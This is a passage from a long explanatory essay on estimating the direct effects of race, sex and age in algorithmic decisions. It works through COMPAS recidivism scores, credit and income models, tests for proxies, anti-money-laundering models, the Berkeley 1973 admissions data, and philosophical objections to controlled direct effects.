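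The measure can be computed for every prediction a deployed system makes, and the later version doesn't need to know the person's race. But computing it requires access to the model's internals. The journalists in Rotterdam had the model file, but the model was made of decision trees, whose output changes in steps and so has no useful slope. The researchers who queried Italian insurance websites had no access to the models.

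### Why slopes suit age better than race

A slope describes the effect of a very small change. That makes sense for age, but a race indicator is always 0 or 1, and a network's output can vary in any way between those values. Suppose the output is 3t² − 2t³, where t is the race indicator. Its slope is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1, so a slope penalty at the recorded values would be zero, but the output rises from 0 to 1 and the CDE is 1. If the output is t − t², the slopes at those values are +1 and −1, but the CDE is zero.

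Edström and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in networks trained on the COMPAS data. In one network, training had reduced the average absolute slope to 0.02 for race and 0.01 for sex, but changing the inputs from 0 to 1 moved the output by an average of 0.08 for race and 0.11 for sex. These figures are on the log-odds scale, where 0.08 is about 2 percentage points for someone with a predicted risk of 50 per cent. In two other networks with relatively stronger penalties on the protected attributes, both measures were zero to two decimal places.

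For discrete attributes, Edström and colleagues recommend penalising the difference itself, |f(1, z) − f(0, z)|, averaged over the rows. This penalty is the mean absolute effect from the first section. Auditors should likewise compute the CDE of race by changing its value rather than relying on a slope.

### Direct effects in the commercial scores

Outsiders can't query the commercial software, so they have to infer direct effects from the recorded scores. Rho and colleagues did this by partial identification, which gives a range of possible values when the data and the graph don't determine a single one. They reduced each variable to two values, for example by recording only whether a score was above 5 and whether an age was over 30. Their algorithm then repeatedly sampled ways in which hidden variables could have produced the records, calculated the effect for each, and reported the range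 containing the middle 95 per cent of 4,000 results.

The range can be wide because very different explanations may fit the data. Young defendants might get high scores because the software uses age, or because something unrecorded influences both age and score. For defendants over 30, Rho and colleagues estimated that being under 30 instead would directly raise the chance of a high score by 3 to 45 percentage points. This is a natural direct effect because it keeps criminal history at the value it had at the person's actual age.

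For race, the lower and upper bounds on the direct effect must both be zero because the causal graph has no arrow from race to the score. African Americans were 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score. The graph also has no path from race to the score through the other variables, so the calculation attributes this whole gap to hidden common causes.

The graph has some support. An algorithm that looks for patterns of statistical independence suggested it, and Rho and colleagues narrowed it down with background knowledge, though they warn that another algorithm or other definitions of the variables could lead to a different graph. The published COMPAS formula also has no term for race. Still, the final calculation assumes this zero, whereas a zero for Kancheti and colleagues' network is measured, and anyone with the network could disprove it by finding one defendant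 whose prediction changes with race.

A zero direct effect of race on the commercial score would also not rule out an influence of socioeconomic status through the questionnaire. One question asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) describe such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*.

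Rudin and colleagues also estimated the effect of age, using stronger assumptions that yield a single curve. They assumed that the score is a sum of separate contributions and that, at most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible risk on everything else. The lowest score at each age then shows how much age contributes. By this estimate, the raw score for general reoffending falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. For the people with these lowest scores, current age equals age at first arrest, so the estimate may combine the effects of both.

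This curve contradicts the published formula, which is linear in age. After subtracting the curve, Rudin and colleagues found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race, and they concluded that ProPublica's regression had handled age wrongly. Only the company could check their assumptions.

### What happens to the other inputs

Removing the direct effect of one input can change the effects of others. Edström and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to −X + Z + W plus noise, where X is protected and correlated with both Z and W. An ordinary network learned slopes close to the true −1, 1 and 1. After training with a penalty like CREDO's, the slope for X was about 0, but the slopes for Z and W had fallen to about 0.5 because the network used them to recover part of the information in X.

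In the COMPAS data, the corresponding risk is that a network which can't use race directly gives prior offences too much or too little weight. Edström and colleagues therefore ask the developer to specify which inputs may legitimately affect the prediction. Here they choose prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. They first train an ordinary network, then adjust it with two penalties. One pushes the slopes for protected attributes towards zero, and the other keeps the slopes for the permitted inputs close to their original values.

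They applied this to the Black and white defendants, treating race, sex and age as protected.

| Training | Accuracy | Slopes for protected attributes | Change in slopes for permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalty on protected attributes only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Weak second penalty added | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Two equal penalties | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

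Accuracy fell further than in Kancheti and colleagues' experiment, probably because this network also had to stop using age, which predicts reoffending well. The network with two equal penalties stayed much closer to the original treatment of prior offences but kept a small direct effect of the protected attributes. Its slopes understated the effects of race and sex.

Edström and colleagues prove that a network can fully meet both goals only if the protected attribute and the permitted input don't interact in their effect on the real outcome. Suppose one more prior offence raised the risk of rearrest by 4 percentage points for defendants under 30 and by 6 points for older ones. A network with no direct effect of age has to use the same figure for both groups, so it must be wrong about at least one.

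## Credit risk and income prediction: when the protected attribute is not an input

The penalties on the COMPAS networks acted on race as an input, but many lenders leave protected attributes out of their models, an approach called fairness through unawareness. The protected attribute's CDE on the prediction is then zero for everyone, but the model can still treat groups differently if its other inputs are proxies for the attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through a combination of details.

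### How a model uses an attribute it never receives

This example is adapted, with invented numbers, from *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* by Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra. Half of a bank's loan applicants are white. Eighty per cent of the white applicants live in wealthy areas, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The bank's clerks ignore addresses, but among applicants with the same salary, they charge white applicants 9 per cent interest and everyone else 11 per cent. The bank then trains a model on the clerks' decisions, without race as an input.

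| Applicant | Clerks' rate | Model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| White, wealthy area | 9% | 9.4% |
| White, poor area | 9% | 10.6% |
| Non-white, wealthy area | 11% | 9.4% |
| Non-white, poor area | 11% | 10.6% |

The model charges more in poor areas only because most people there are not white. Dropping race reduces the average gap between the groups from 2 points to 0.72. White applicants in poor areas now pay part of a surcharge that the clerks never applied to them.

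A short formula gives the size of this leak. Write A for the protected attribute (1 for one group, 0 for the other) and x for a person's other inputs. The most accurate prediction that uses only x is

m(x) + b(x) · d(x),

where m(x) is the average outcome for group 0 at those inputs, d(x) is how much higher the average is for group 1 at the same inputs, and b(x) is the share of people with those inputs who belong to group 1. In a poor area, this is 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 10.6. A leak therefore needs two things: inputs that predict the attribute, and a difference in outcomes that remains between people whose inputs are the same.

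### Testing for proxies

Most tests for proxies measure only how well the inputs predict the attribute. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models to predict the sex of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers from their other data. The best model reached an area under the curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Age was the strongest predictor, and the credit limit and recent bills also helped somewhat. The credit models produced impact ratios close to 1. Navya and colleagues conclude that the credit models discriminate through proxies, but their reconstruction test measures only b(x). If men and women with the same finances default equally often, d(x) is zero and a credit model has no effect of sex to pick up through its other inputs, however well those inputs predict sex.

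Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, tests each input separately and looks for its most revealing range of values, because an input can have a low overall correlation with a group and still identify some of its members. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, also adjusts the test for the size of the group. Suppose an input failed whenever some range of its values contained at least 95 per cent members of one group. For a group that makes up half the population, the input would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, it would have to multiply them by about 614, so the test would hardly ever protect small groups. Sharma instead fixes the multiplier B and computes the threshold from the group's share π:

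T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the threshold for the 3 per cent group is 37 per cent. The lender still has to choose B. Living in a poor area multiplies the odds of being non-white by only 4 in the loan example, so area would pass this test even though it accounts for the whole remaining gap. Inputs that predict group membership weakly on their own but strongly in combination would also pass.

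If an input fails, Sharma recommends trying to adjust it before deciding to delete it. For instance, a long credit history can reveal that someone is old, but a lender could cap the recorded length at some number of years and keep most of the information about credit.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes another test, which measures how much an input acts as a proxy for the protected attribute. The test adds the attribute back into a regression and checks whether the input's coefficient changes. In the loan example, living in a wealthy area lowers the rate by 1.2 points when race is omitted but has no effect when race is included, so area was acting only as a proxy for race. The paper suggests this test for New York's insurance rules, which require insurers to show that their variables aren't unlawful proxies for a protected class.

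An outside auditor who cannot retrain the model can alter the data instead, as Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) do in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*. They shift each input so that its distribution is the same in every group, which makes the protected attribute hard to guess from any single input, and then measure how much accuracy the unchanged model loses. This detects redlining (refusing loans by neighbourhood), which a direct test of race would miss. But it also alters inputs such as income, which may differ between groups and have a legitimate bearing on the loan. The lost accuracy therefore reflects both the use of proxies and effects that many people would accept.

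### Training a model not to learn the direct effect

In *Counterfactual fairness*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), who worked at the credit agency Experian, try to keep the legitimate effects and remove only the leak. They start from the CDE of the attribute on the real outcome, such as whether a customer repays, and call a model fair if it does not learn that effect. The developer needs the attribute to train the model, but the model does not receive it when making predictions.

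The CDE on a real outcome requires assumptions that the CDE on a prediction does not:

- Nothing influences both the attribute and the outcome.
- Among people with the same attribute, nothing unrecorded influences both the other inputs and the outcome.
- Both groups occur at every combination of inputs, which is the overlap condition.

Under these assumptions, d(x) is the CDE at x. Di Stefano and colleagues argue that attributes like sex are usually fixed at birth, so few things could influence them. They offer no similar argument for the other inputs, for which the assumption is doubtful in lending. Family wealth, for example, can affect both a customer's account balance and whether they repay. Overlap weakens as the proxies get stronger. If the inputs fully reveal a person's group, nobody in the other group has the same inputs, so no comparison is possible.

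Estimating d(x) separately for every combination of inputs would be slow, and the method has to repeat a similar estimate in every round of training. Di Stefano and colleagues therefore reduce the inputs to one number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a person belongs to group 1 given their other inputs, written b(x) in the leak formula. Among people with the same propensity score, the other inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so comparing the groups' average outcomes gives the average CDE for people with that score. Averaging over everyone's scores gives the average CDE for the population.

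The method treats the CDE as roughly constant among people with the same score. This assumption can fail because two people can both score 0.7, one because of their occupation and the other because of their address. If their direct effects are opposite, the effects cancel and the method makes no correction.

Next comes a corrected target. In the simplest version, the developer fits the real outcomes with the regression

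α₀ + α₁b + β₀A,

where β₀ is the direct effect. The correction subtracts half of β₀ from group 1 and adds half to group 0, so both groups have the same target at any given score. For the clerks' interest rates, the regression is 9 + 0b + 2A and the corrected target is 10 per cent for everyone. If the groups also differed in salary, the target would still differ between them on average, because the correction leaves indirect effects in place.

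The last step is the penalty. In each round of training, the developer fits the same regression to the model's current predictions. For the model that never saw race, the result is 9 + 2b + 0A: the 2 points have moved from race to the propensity score. The training then minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty,

where the penalty is the square of the coefficient on A plus the squared distance between the coefficient on b and its value in the corrected target. In the example this is 0² + (2 − 0)² = 4. The coefficient on A should always be close to zero in a model that doesn't receive A, since the groups have the same inputs at a given score. The coefficient on b does most of the work.

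That part of the penalty applies only when the model's coefficient is larger in absolute value than the target. Suppose the target is −3 because of differences in salary, and the direct effect is +2. The model's coefficient is then −1, which incurs no penalty even though the model has absorbed the whole direct effect. The method can therefore miss a direct effect that offsets an indirect one. In Rotterdam, sex had opposing effects of this kind on women's scores.

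### Results on income and credit data

Di Stefano and colleagues first simulated data on 100,000 people, so the causes of the outcome were known. Ten inputs affected the outcome and were unrelated to the attribute. Four were mediators, which also affected the outcome but were higher on average in group 1. Two were pure proxies, which were higher on average in group 1 but had no effect on the outcome. The attribute had a large direct effect on the outcome but was not an input to the model, a logistic regression. As λ increased, the coefficients of the proxies shrank towards zero. The coefficients of the mediators shrank only to about the same size as those of the ten unrelated inputs. This is correct because all fourteen had the same effect in the simulation. A penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions moved the coefficients far from their true values and usually reduced accuracy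 more.

They then used two real datasets. UCI Adult contains 48,842 census records, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. The other dataset has 58 variables from the current accounts of 71,809 Experian customers, used to predict who will repay, and the protected attribute is whether the customer is over 50. The table compares no penalty with the strongest penalty, λ = 0.975. XGBoost is a program that builds gradient boosting machines like Rotterdam's.

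| Data and model | Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty | Parity difference, no penalty | Parity difference, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Adult, logistic regression | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Credit, XGBoost | Precision | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | Precision | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

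Precision here is the share of approved customers who repay. For XGBoost, the share who default rises from 4 to 11 per cent, which would be expensive for a lender, though Di Stefano and colleagues describe their performance losses as small. Logistic regression changes little, and they suspect this is because the model is too simple to reconstruct the direct effect from the other inputs.

The statistical parity difference is an imperfect test of the method because it includes the indirect effects that the method is meant to keep. The remaining difference of 0.06 on the Adult data could be entirely indirect or include some leftover leak. Only the simulation had a known direct effect to check against. On the real data, the best evidence is that the regression coefficients moved towards their targets, but this evidence depends on the same assumptions as the rest of the method.

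### Which inputs count as fair

The size of the direct effect also depends on which inputs the developer allows. Di Stefano and colleagues set three conditions for a fair input: it was not measured before the protected attribute, it does not directly measure a discriminatory attribute (alone or combined with others), and it is relevant to the task. They count income as fair in a lending decision, but not blood pressure or the race of the applicant's mother.

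They acknowledge that any effect through a variable outside this list becomes part of the CDE. In the Adult experiment, they left out marital status, relationship, race and native country. If sex affects income partly through marriage, their method treats that part as a direct effect of sex and tries to remove it. A developer who considered marital status fair would estimate a different direct effect from the same records and train a different model. The CDE on a prediction doesn't depend on this judgment, because the model's inputs determine what the auditor holds fixed.

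Researchers sometimes leave a variable out deliberately. For an office job, an employer might find it acceptable for sex to affect hiring through education but not through physical strength. Di Stefano and colleagues would leave strength out because it is irrelevant to the job, so the effect of sex through strength would count as direct and be removed. More often, a variable is missing because nobody recorded it. If people over 50 repay more reliably because they have savings at another bank, the method attributes the difference to age.

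The meaning of the direct effect also depends on the outcome being predicted. When the outcome is a clerk's decision, a direct effect suggests that the clerk discriminated. When it is repayment, the effect may be a true difference in risk between people who look the same in the data, in which case removing it makes the predictions less accurate. A lender might still have to remove it, since the Finnish tribunal rejected the use of gender even though men defaulted more often.

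### Keeping the effects of other inputs unchanged

Grabowicz and colleagues say that a model induces discrimination when it changes the CDE of an input associated with the protected attribute, compared with the process that produced the data. Moving an applicant from a poor area to a wealthy one did not change the clerks' rate but lowered the model's by 1.2 points, so the model induced discrimination through area. An auditor can measure the 1.2-point change by querying the model, but that alone doesn't show discrimination, because area might also have affected the clerks' decisions. The auditor also needs an estimate of area's effect on those decisions.

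To summarise effects over a population, Grabowicz and colleagues use the marginal direct effect, which is another name for the average CDE. They prefer it to the natural direct effect (NDE) for two reasons. The NDE requires a reference group, and they consider that choice arbitrary. The NDE also depends on whether race influences where people live or is merely associated with it, which does not affect how the clerks treat race.

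Their remedy is to include the protected attribute in training and average it out afterwards:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the inputs, including race.
2. To score an applicant, run the model once for each race and ignore the applicant's own.
3. Average the results, weighted by each race's share of the population.

In the loan example, the full model learns the clerks' rule, and the average is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 11 = 10 per cent for everyone, in either area. Neither race nor area then has a direct effect. Because race was available during training, the model did not use area as a proxy for it.

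Grabowicz and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which they increased the correlation between one input and the protected attribute. The influence of that input grew with the correlation in a model trained without the attribute, but stayed the same in the averaged model, which also had a smaller gap between the groups' favourable predictions. They also simulated an outcome that one input did not affect. Exponentiated gradient, the algorithm that increased a direct effect in the Boston housing data, relied more on this irrelevant input as it became a better proxy for the protected attribute, because doing so helped satisfy the constraint on group differences.

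On COMPAS, German credit and Adult data, the averaged model kept roughly the original influence of the two inputs most correlated with the protected attribute. Most of the competing methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they either used the protected attribute, changed the influence of at least one of those inputs, or lost considerable accuracy. Grabowicz and colleagues removed 500 African Americans who did not reoffend from the COMPAS data to increase its racial bias, so the COMPAS result doesn't describe the original records. Every model was a logistic regression. A more flexible model may give unreliable scores when the developer changes race in a row where overlap fails, as the random forest did in the salary example.

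Averaging also preserves the influence of inputs that discrimination has already affected. If employers pay women less for the same skills, a lender that uses salary lets that pay gap affect its loan decisions. Grabowicz and colleagues would have the lender first correct the salaries with the same method and then train the loan model. The correction requires data on skills, which a bank rarely has.

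All these methods for removing the leak need the protected attribute for the people in the training data. Lenders often don't have it and, as Sharma notes, estimate race from names and addresses instead. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that such estimates make disparities look smaller than they are, even when most of the estimates are right, and can create false signs of unfairness. A developer who relies on them may underestimate the direct effect and remove too little of it.

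### How much of a gap is direct

Removing the direct effect helps little if most of the gap between groups comes through other inputs. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) estimated the direct effect and the effect through other inputs for 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders rejected 17.0 per cent of Black applicants and 9.5 per cent of white applicants. The method draws financial profiles at random from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods, then estimates each profile's chance of rejection as if the applicant were Black and as if the applicant were white.

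| Part of the gap | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through applicants' finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Total | 7.9 | not stated |

Debt relative to income accounted for 2.4 points of the indirect part, the largest share. If these estimates are right, a model trained on the lenders' decisions would reproduce most of the gap even without learning a direct effect of race.

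The figure of 1.9 points is much less certain than the CDE of a classifier, because Rajamanickam studied past decisions and could not query the lenders. The estimate compares Black and white applicants with the same recorded finances. It can be biased if something unrecorded affects both finances and decisions, just as a comparison of smokers and non-smokers with the same blood pressure can be. Rajamanickam says the method allows for such factors, but the proof works only without them. The data also contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved applicants and from the lenders' stated reasons for rejected ones, so a variable that should precede the decision is partly derived from it.

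Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, could query their models, which flag suspicious bank transfers. Country was an input to these models, and the study treated an account's activity as a mediator between country and the prediction. Changing the sending country to the United States and letting activity respond altered between 0.14 and 0.21 per cent of predictions, depending on the model. These rates are not negligible, because a working model flags very few transfers when only about 0.1 per cent are labelled as laundering.

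For an XGBoost model, the direct effect of a typical country was −1 per cent of the flagging rate for US transfers, while the effect through activity was +51 per cent. An auditor who changed only the country would have found almost no effect for most countries, and deleting the country column would have left the larger effect in place. But in a graph neural network, which also uses the links between accounts, the direct effects of country ranged from −79 to +590 per cent. Adding country and activity raised this network's F1 score, a measure of detection from 0 to 1, from 0.20 to 0.42. Another network detected laundering better and had much smaller direct effects, so good detection did not require a strong dependence on country. The transfers were simulated, with US accounts much more active than the others, which probably explains why the effect through activity was similar for most countries.

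Barach examined the disparity between groups that remains after correcting individual decisions. In the experiments, the hiring tool reset only the columns for sex, race and age. On the Adult data, where a prediction of high income stood in for advancing a job candidate, this changed 8.0 per cent of decisions. Adopting all the changed decisions raised the impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for non-white people. Both ratios are still below 0.80, the usual American threshold for concern.

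Most of that improvement came from rejecting candidates the original model had advanced. Only 0.9 per cent of decisions changed from rejection to advancement, so the other 7.1 per cent must have changed the other way. The original model advanced 12.8 per cent of candidates, and the corrected decisions would advance about 6.6 per cent. This is strange for reference values that are supposed to represent the favoured groups, and an employer should find out why it happened before correcting any decisions automatically.

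Barach attributes the remaining gap to "proxy leakage" through education and working hours. The term better fits a model trained without sex as an input. This model had sex as an input, so using working hours as a substitute for it would have added little to its predictions. Much of the remaining gap may simply come from differences in education and hours. To check, Barach could retrain the model without sex, race and age and see how much the coefficients for education and hours change.

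## Berkeley admissions: what is held fixed, and whether sex can be changed alone

Barach could overwrite the sex column in a hiring tool's data and run the tool again, but researchers can't do this with a committee, so they have to estimate direct effects from records of past decisions. The best-known estimate concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Critics of direct effects also cite it, because it treats an applicant's choice of department as separate from the applicant's sex.

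### The admission figures

For autumn 1973, Berkeley considered 12,763 applications to 101 graduate departments and programmes. It admitted 44 per cent of the 8,442 men and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that Berkeley admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if men and women had had the same admission rate. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that the lawsuit against the university mentioned in many later accounts never existed.

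Each department's faculty largely decided who got in, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for women's lower overall admission rate. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which had over a third of all applicants. The last column is the women's admission rate minus the men's, an estimate of the CDE of being a woman in each department.

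| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Estimated CDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |

Together, these six departments admitted 44.5 per cent of the men and 30.3 per cent of the women, a gap of −14 points, yet women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of them. Just over half the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7 per cent of the women did. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

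The average CDE depends on whose applications are used to weight the departments. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women, so the estimated average CDE is +4 percentage points. Weighting by the men's applications gives +7, and weighting by the women's gives about zero. The average weighted by women's applications is the NDE with "woman" as the reference value. It corresponds to one of Pearl's thought experiments, in which the women apply to the same departments but write "male" on the form.

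Nearly all of the +4 comes from department A, the only one of the six departments whose difference is too large to attribute to chance. The figure for department B is based on only 25 women.

Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by its number of women applicants and added up the results. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women admitted across the campus, and Berkeley admitted 1,493. In the four previous years, the same calculation gave differences between −4 and +25, which could easily be chance. They concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields.

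### Why the figures are only estimates

The differences in the table equal CDEs only if the men and women who applied to each department were alike in everything else that affected admission. Bickel and colleagues stated this assumption. Their analysis did not include grades or test scores, and they acknowledged that men and women had not been equally prepared for some fields, particularly those that required mathematics.

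Sorting applicants by department can also create a difference between the men and women in each group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s, using state of residence as the unrecorded factor. The invented example below uses preparation in mathematics instead.

A university has two departments, engineering and English, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. Half the men and half the women are strong in mathematics. English ignores mathematical ability and admits 30 per cent of its applicants, whatever their sex. Engineering prefers applicants who are strong in mathematics and lowers every woman's chance of admission by 10 percentage points.

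| Engineering applicants | Men | Men admitted | Women | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in mathematics | 400 | 70% | 150 | 60% |
| Weak in mathematics | 400 | 30% | 50 | 20% |
| All | 800 | 50% | 200 | 50% |

The other 200 men and 800 women apply to English. Overall, the university admits 46 per cent of the men and 34 per cent of the women, but each department admits men and women at the same rate. The CDE of being a woman in engineering is still −10 points, but anyone who didn't know about the mathematics would conclude that both departments were fair.

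The effect of sex disappears from the totals because 75 per cent of the women who apply to engineering are strong in mathematics, compared with 50 per cent of the men, perhaps because someone discouraged weaker women from applying. Sex and mathematical preparation are unrelated among the 2,000 applicants, but they become related among those who choose engineering, because both influence the choice. This makes the choice a collider, a variable that two others influence. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) warns that comparing only cases with the same value of a collider can create a correlation between its causes. If the university assigned everyone to engineering, the department would admit 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, and the effect would be visible.

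The bias can also make a fair department look unfair. If engineering stopped penalising women, it would admit 60 per cent of female applicants and 50 per cent of male applicants, and would seem to favour women. The table is consistent with this explanation for Department A's +20 points at Berkeley, but also with real favour towards women. Bickel and colleagues thought that committees which admitted more women than expected were mostly trying to make up for long-standing shortages of women.

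### How far the effect could be from the estimate

Bhadane and colleagues work out how large the CDE could be if hidden factors of any strength may influence both the choice of department and admission. For a department d, it lies between

P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1

and

1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man),

where each probability is a share of all the women or all the men, whichever department they applied to. About 5 per cent of the women in the six-department data applied to A and got in, and about 12 per cent of the men applied to A and did not. The lower limit is therefore about −83 points. A similar calculation puts the upper limit at about +80. The range is this wide because 94 per cent of the women and 69 per cent of the men applied elsewhere, and nobody knows how department A would have treated them.

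Bhadane and colleagues tested whether zero lay between the limits for every department, and it did in all of the million simulated datasets they drew to allow for chance. They conclude that these records can't settle whether Berkeley's admissions were fair. That is right, but the test could not have come out otherwise, because a department can fail it only if the share of women who apply there and the share of men who apply there add up to more than 100 per cent. The highest total is 44 per cent, for department C, where 32 per cent of the women and 12 per cent of the men applied. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, they would have passed.

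In practice, nobody would accept that a hidden factor explains a pattern like that. Narrower limits require either an assumption about how strong the hidden factors can be, or having records of those factors and a good argument for which ones to adjust for.

None of this affects an audit of a classifier, because the auditor sets every input.

### The objection that sex is not a separate cause

Hidden factors are a problem of missing data, but the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the CDE itself. To describe the CDE of sex on admission to Berkeley's mathematics department, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) imagines that everyone has to apply to mathematics, then compares what happens if everyone reports being male with what happens if everyone reports being female. Their argument against using the CDE to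 detect discrimination has five steps.

1. The calculation assumes modularity, which means that someone could change one part of the system (sex, or the choice of department) without changing how the other parts work or what they mean.
2. Some features of a thing are part of what it is, and are not effects of it. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass are part of what Catholicism consists of. Asking for the effect of being Catholic apart from all such beliefs and practices makes little sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call these relations constitutive, as opposed to causal.
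3. Sex as a social category also consists partly of social patterns. One of them is that people see mathematics as a male subject and that more men than women apply to study it.
4. If men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, being a woman would therefore mean something different. The effect of sex in that imagined world need not tell us about its effect in ours.
5. The same patterns explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive kind of wrong. A professor who rejects applicants with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but people with attached earlobes don't have a lower standing in society. If we strip the social patterns away to isolate sex, we lose the reason for caring about its effect.

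They conclude that there is little moral or metaphysical justification for separating the direct effects of sex from the indirect ones. They want researchers to first set out which social facts make up the category of sex, and then argue about which treatment of it is fair.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter can easily describe a Catholic candidate who never goes to Mass, but they argue that this candidate's absence from Mass doesn't separate Mass from Catholicism in society at large. Their argument doesn't depend on any practical difficulty in changing a person's sex. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, an earlier article on race, likewise says that the debate about whether anyone can manipulate race has "proceeded on the wrong terms".

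Step 3 depends on which theory of the category one accepts. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "thick" accounts of race, which include social conditions such as housing and employment, from "thin" ones, which include only appearance and ancestry. On a thin account, a person's education can be an effect of race in the ordinary causal sense. A thin account of sex would likewise exclude choice of department, so step 4 would not follow.

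Step 4 is also weaker for one application than for a whole population. Making everyone apply to mathematics would change what the subject means to people, but changing the entry for sex on one woman's application would not, and women do in fact apply to mathematics departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that researchers study individual cases only to learn about general relations between categories. That is true of much social science, but an applicant who complains about a rejection wants to know about that particular rejection.

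### Changing what the decision maker sees

A common answer to the objection is that an audit changes only what the decision maker perceives. A committee member who reads "female" on a form responds to the word, so the applicant need not change. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, develops a version of this answer for race, in which the auditor manipulates a signal, such as a name on a résumé. Weinberger considers the approach compatible with the view that race is a social construct.

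The experiment is well defined because an auditor can send a committee two copies of a file that differ in one word, and any systematic difference in the response must come from that word. But changing the word may also change how the committee interprets the other entries. For example, it might regard a degree in physics as routine for a man and as a sign of unusual determination in a woman. The CDE includes the effect of this change in meaning. It therefore measures the effect of the label in the context of the file, and an auditor can't report it as the effect of sex apart from everything people associate with sex.

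The auditor also has to decide what counts as a signal. Weinberger says this question is partly sociological and partly normative. Suppose an application lists a women's college. An auditor who changes the entry for sex can keep the college, which may look odd, or change it too, but then the effect includes any difference in the colleges' reputations. In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that every experiment on discrimination relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment is fair in light of it. They don't consider such experiments impossible or misguided, but researchers who leave these theories unstated make their results look more objective than they are.

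### Changing a column of data

With a classifier, the auditor doesn't have to worry about how a reader interprets the file, because changing the entry for sex leaves the function and the other inputs unchanged. Modularity therefore holds by construction, and the CDE of the sex column is a property of the program, regardless of what sex is.

Hu's criticism still extends to algorithms. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes Hu's view that it is incoherent to identify racial discrimination by imagining that a person's race changes while their qualifications and other attributes stay the same. This criticism fails against the calculation itself, because one auditor can do the calculation and another can check it. It is a stronger objection to inferring "the program does not discriminate by sex" from "the column has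 no effect".

Suppose an admissions program has a column for sex but ignores it, and deducts points for a degree from a women's college. The CDE of the column is zero for everyone. Someone who thinks of sex as a physical trait could call the deduction an indirect effect of sex. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, attending a women's college may be part of the social position of women, so the program acts on sex itself. The query result is the same on both views, and no further query would show which view is right. The dispute over *Bostock* had the same form, because whether sex had an effect depended on how the judges described the other input.

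### A narrower claim

One can also drop the claim that the CDE measures sex discrimination as a whole, and claim only that it shows whether a decision maker treats two files differently when nothing but the stated sex differs. This narrower claim doesn't require a view about what sex consists of, and it is close to what courts need when they ask what would have happened to a claimant of the other sex.

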